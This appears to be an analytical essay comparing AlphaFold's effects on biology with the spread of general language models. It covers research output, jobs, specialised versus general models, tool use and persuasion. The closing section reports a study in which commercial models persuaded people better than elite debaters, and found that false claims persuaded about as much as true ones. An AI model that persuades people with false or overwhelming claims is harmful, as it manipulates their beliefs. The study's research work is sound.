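DeepMind entered this version in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Competitors predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The contest's main scale runs to 100, and the organisers treated a score of 90 as equal in accuracy to an experiment. Winners rarely averaged over 40 before 2018, when an earlier AlphaFold scored almost 60. The 2020 version scored nearly 90. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. On a later set of more than 3,000 proteins that didn't closely resemble its training examples, its typical error was 1.46 ångströms.

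In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) put 365,000 protein structure predictions in a free database. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* now count 241 million, and EMBL says more than three million people have used them. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, and the other half to David Baker for designing new proteins.

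To estimate the value of AlphaFold's predictions, we need to know what biologists did differently once they had them. The cost of solving the same structures in laboratories would overstate that value. At $100,000 each, 241 million structures would cost about $24 trillion, most of a year's output for the United States, and nobody would have paid for more than a tiny fraction of them.

### What biologists did with the predictions

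Laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold's predictions came out. Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures that researchers deposited in the public Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, and found no fall after the release. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

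One reason is that a prediction can't replace every experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. Another reason may be that people who have spent years learning to solve structures by experiment prefer to continue.

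The predictions did make some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually begin with the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit their measurements. When no similar structure existed, only about half of projects could use this method, but that share rose by 21 percentage points after the release. By the end of the period, among projects that used the method on such proteins and reported their starting structure, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

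Hill and Stein looked for effects on the rest of biology by comparing research on about 547,000 proteins whose structures AlphaFold had predicted. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so biologists learned little new about them from the predictions. Research on the others rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on that 8%, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. These figures exclude papers that merely report a structure.

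The biochemist Andrea Pauli and her colleagues were studying how Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds to Bouncer. Their subsequent experiments supported this.

The comparison shows a change in what biologists study, but not necessarily an increase in how much they discover, because some may have moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones. The preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also finds that the share of experimental projects on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the fall stopped after AlphaFold's release. This change of direction is still a considerable achievement, since many people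 had feared that AI would concentrate research on subjects with plenty of data.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), however, find in *AI in Science* that researchers who built on AlphaFold deposited 45% to 49% more experimental structures. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the study as independent, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which conducted it, acknowledges the company's support. The finding needn't contradict the flat total. Sun and colleagues report that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold. If those researchers had deposited 45% more because of it, the total would be only about 7% higher, which would be easy to miss. But Hill and Stein cite evidence that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match users with similar non-users, but matching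 can't remove every such difference. They also found that users published only 2.5% more papers.

It is unclear whether AlphaFold has made science more equal. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) finds that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals. But another study, cited by Hill and Stein, finds a wider gap in citations between leading researchers and the rest.

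Drug research has changed less. Hill and Stein found no increase in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins, though their estimate is imprecise and drug companies keep much of this work secret. There is good reason to expect a delay, because biologists first have to find out whether binding to one of these proteins would treat a disease. Choosing the right protein also seems to be the weak point of AI-designed drugs.

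AlphaFold predicted protein structures almost perfectly, which had been one of the hardest tasks in biology, but the steps before and after prediction continued to limit progress. If the predictions disappeared, laboratories could probably keep solving structures at about the present rate, though unfamiliar proteins would be harder. So far, that makes AlphaFold a weaker example of transformation by a narrow program than the older software for searching and assembling DNA sequences.

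### The spread of general models

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model trained first to predict the next word and then to follow instructions. It had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, according to Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. That is over 200 times the number of people who have ever used the AlphaFold database. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people have a reason to look up a protein, and AlphaFold may already have reached a large share of those who do.

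Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary with the question asked. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau, whose survey includes many small firms, found that only about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, far fewer than in the survey of executives by Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues. The Bureau's figure has risen since then, partly because the Bureau broadened its question.

OpenAI's revenue reportedly grew from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, and it has continued to rise quickly, though the company was spending more than it earned. Revenue shows that customers expect a benefit, but it does not measure whether they get one. It is also a poor way to compare OpenAI's models with AlphaFold, whose predictions are free.

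Some of the best evidence of higher output comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15%. New workers gained the most. In three experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26%, though that estimate is imprecise. Both assistants used general models that companies had adapted to one kind of work, so these results are partly evidence for specialisation.

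Gains like these don't necessarily affect pay or employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but the records showed almost no effect on earnings or hours. The data mostly predate the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

Some evidence suggests that AI has harmed young workers in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that by mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs, and the gap has not closed since. Their payroll data cover millions of workers, and they controlled for shocks that hit whole firms. But technology companies had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose just as ChatGPT appeared, so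 AI may not explain the whole gap.

These results are mixed, but they cover far more of the economy than AlphaFold does. They include the pay of Danish office workers, which AlphaFold is unlikely to affect.

### Breadth, ease of use or investment?

Ease of use mattered for language models. Developers could pay for access to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, from 2020, but most people noticed the technology only when OpenAI released an improved version on a free chat page.

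Ease of use mattered for AlphaFold too. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that structural biologists worked more with computer scientists after AlphaFold appeared, but that this effect weakened from 2022 to 2024. It suggests that simpler tools had made the help less necessary. Nobody needs a computer scientist to look up a structure in AlphaFold's free database, but the database still has millions of users instead of hundreds of millions, because making a tool easier can only bring in people who have a use for it.

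Investment is harder to separate from breadth. Training AlphaFold took DeepMind about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores and cost very little compared with training a leading language model. Companies spend so much on language models largely because they expect to sell them to almost everyone.

AlphaFold was also more expensive than it looks, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent five decades working out. At $100,000 each, the roughly 130,000 unique structures now in the public archive would have cost about $13 billion. Governments paid for most of this work, and without it DeepMind would have had little to train on. Dairy breeders had a similar advantage in their decades of milk records. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can make progress on a bottleneck when the problem is clearly defined and the data already exist.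 Few sciences have such a problem, which probably explains why there are so few systems like AlphaFold.

AlphaFold and ChatGPT both use a Transformer, a kind of neural network (Fortune, 2025), so the technique doesn't explain why general models have spread so much further. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on proteins, while OpenAI trained ChatGPT on text about nearly everything. This breadth seems to be the main reason for the difference, since it determined how many people could use general models and helped attract the money to build them. Ease of use then determined how quickly people adopted them.

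### Who wins on the same task?

General models are more widely used than specialised ones, but they aren't necessarily better at a particular task. In chemistry, which kind does better depends on whether the task involves words or measurements. Adrian Mirza, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues tested language models on more than 2,700 chemistry questions in 2025. The best models outscored the best human chemists who took part, though they failed on some basic tasks and were often confident when wrong. In tests by Ebner and colleagues, the specialised DeepTox easily beat a general language model at predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure.

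FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, tried to combine the advantages of narrow and general models. In 2025 it made ether0 by training a fairly small general model on about 640,000 chemistry problems. FutureHouse reported that ether0 beat leading general models and human experts at designing molecules. It also said that ether0 needed less data than models built only for chemistry, perhaps because the original model's training had already covered some chemistry.

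Broad models in genomics sometimes predict no better than simple methods. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on predicting how a cell's gene activity responds when scientists alter one or two genes. Five were "foundation models", which learn from very large collections of cells and are meant to be useful for many purposes. None of the seven beat deliberately simple methods, such as estimating the effect of altering two genes by adding the effects of altering each one. The foundation models were trained on cells, not language, so the result is evidence about broad models within one science more than about ChatGPT.

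Lending data come in tables, with a row for each borrower. If a row is written out as a sentence, a language model can predict from it whether the borrower will default. Stefan Hegselmann and colleagues found in 2023 that this approach could compete with standard methods mainly when there were very few examples to learn from, so it is less likely to help a lender with thousands of past loans.

The strongest recent challenge to the standard methods came from TabPFN, a model that Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described in 2025. They had trained it on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it can predict a missing column in seconds, and it beat methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN could score borrowers, patients or machine parts, which makes it broad for a credit model, but it is much narrower than ChatGPT because it can't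 write text. Large lenders have far more than 10,000 loans on record, so the result may not apply to them.

Specialised systems tend to perform better when there are plenty of measurements of exactly the right kind, while general-purpose models do best when the problem is stated in words or examples are scarce. Companies have since replaced most of the general-purpose models tested, so the gaps may have narrowed.

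### General models that use specialised tools

General-purpose models and specialized tools can also be used together. In 2023 Qiao Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health taught a language model to send requests to public genetics databases and to the sequence search program BLAST. Their system, GeneGPT, scored 0.83 out of 1 on a set of genetics questions, while ChatGPT on its own scored 0.12. One type of question was which part of the human genome a string of letters comes from. ChatGPT could interpret such a question but not answer it. BLAST could find the answer but couldn't process a question in plain English, so GeneGPT's language model turned the question into a BLAST search.

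ChemCrow, which Andres Bran, Philippe Schwaller and colleagues published in 2024, gave the language model GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, including one that plans syntheses. ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and an automated laboratory made them.

The narrow tool and the general model share the credit for what they do together. A single-task program relies on people or other software for the steps before and after its own. A general model can do much of that work by turning a question into the right input and passing the result to the next tool. It can also do some of the connecting that Drexler's catalogue of narrow services would need, so a narrow tool may become more useful without getting any better at its own task.

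A general-purpose model may also pick the wrong tool or misread a correct result, and someone who couldn't have used the tool directly may not notice the mistake.

### Persuasion

People listed persuasion among dangerous single skills long before any machine was good at it. IBM built a system specifically for debating, but it still fell short of professional debaters when its developers published their results in 2021. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that general models have since gone further than IBM's system.

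In their main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to change their minds. They didn't know which it was. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and they could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

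| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

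The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

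In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. The participants were volunteers paid to talk to a stranger about political topics for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unpaid. The study covers only text, and friends or politicians might be more persuasive than strangers. For small advantages to compound, as Kokotajlo worries they could, people would have to have such conversations repeatedly, which the experiments didn't test.

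The winning systems were ordinary commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information. This is further evidence that persuasion isn't one narrow skill. Kokotajlo was right that strong persuasion tools could arrive before fully general intelligence, but they arrived in systems that could already do a very broad range of tasks.

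Specialised training can still improve a language model. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that extra training for persuasion could make one up to 51% more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the newer work, doesn't let researchers share most of the conversations, partly because someone could use them to train such a model.

Persuasion is also harder to control now that general-purpose models can do it. A government could ban a program built only to persuade without losing much else. But a chatbot persuades by quickly finding and explaining relevant facts, which is also what people want when they ask it for homework help.
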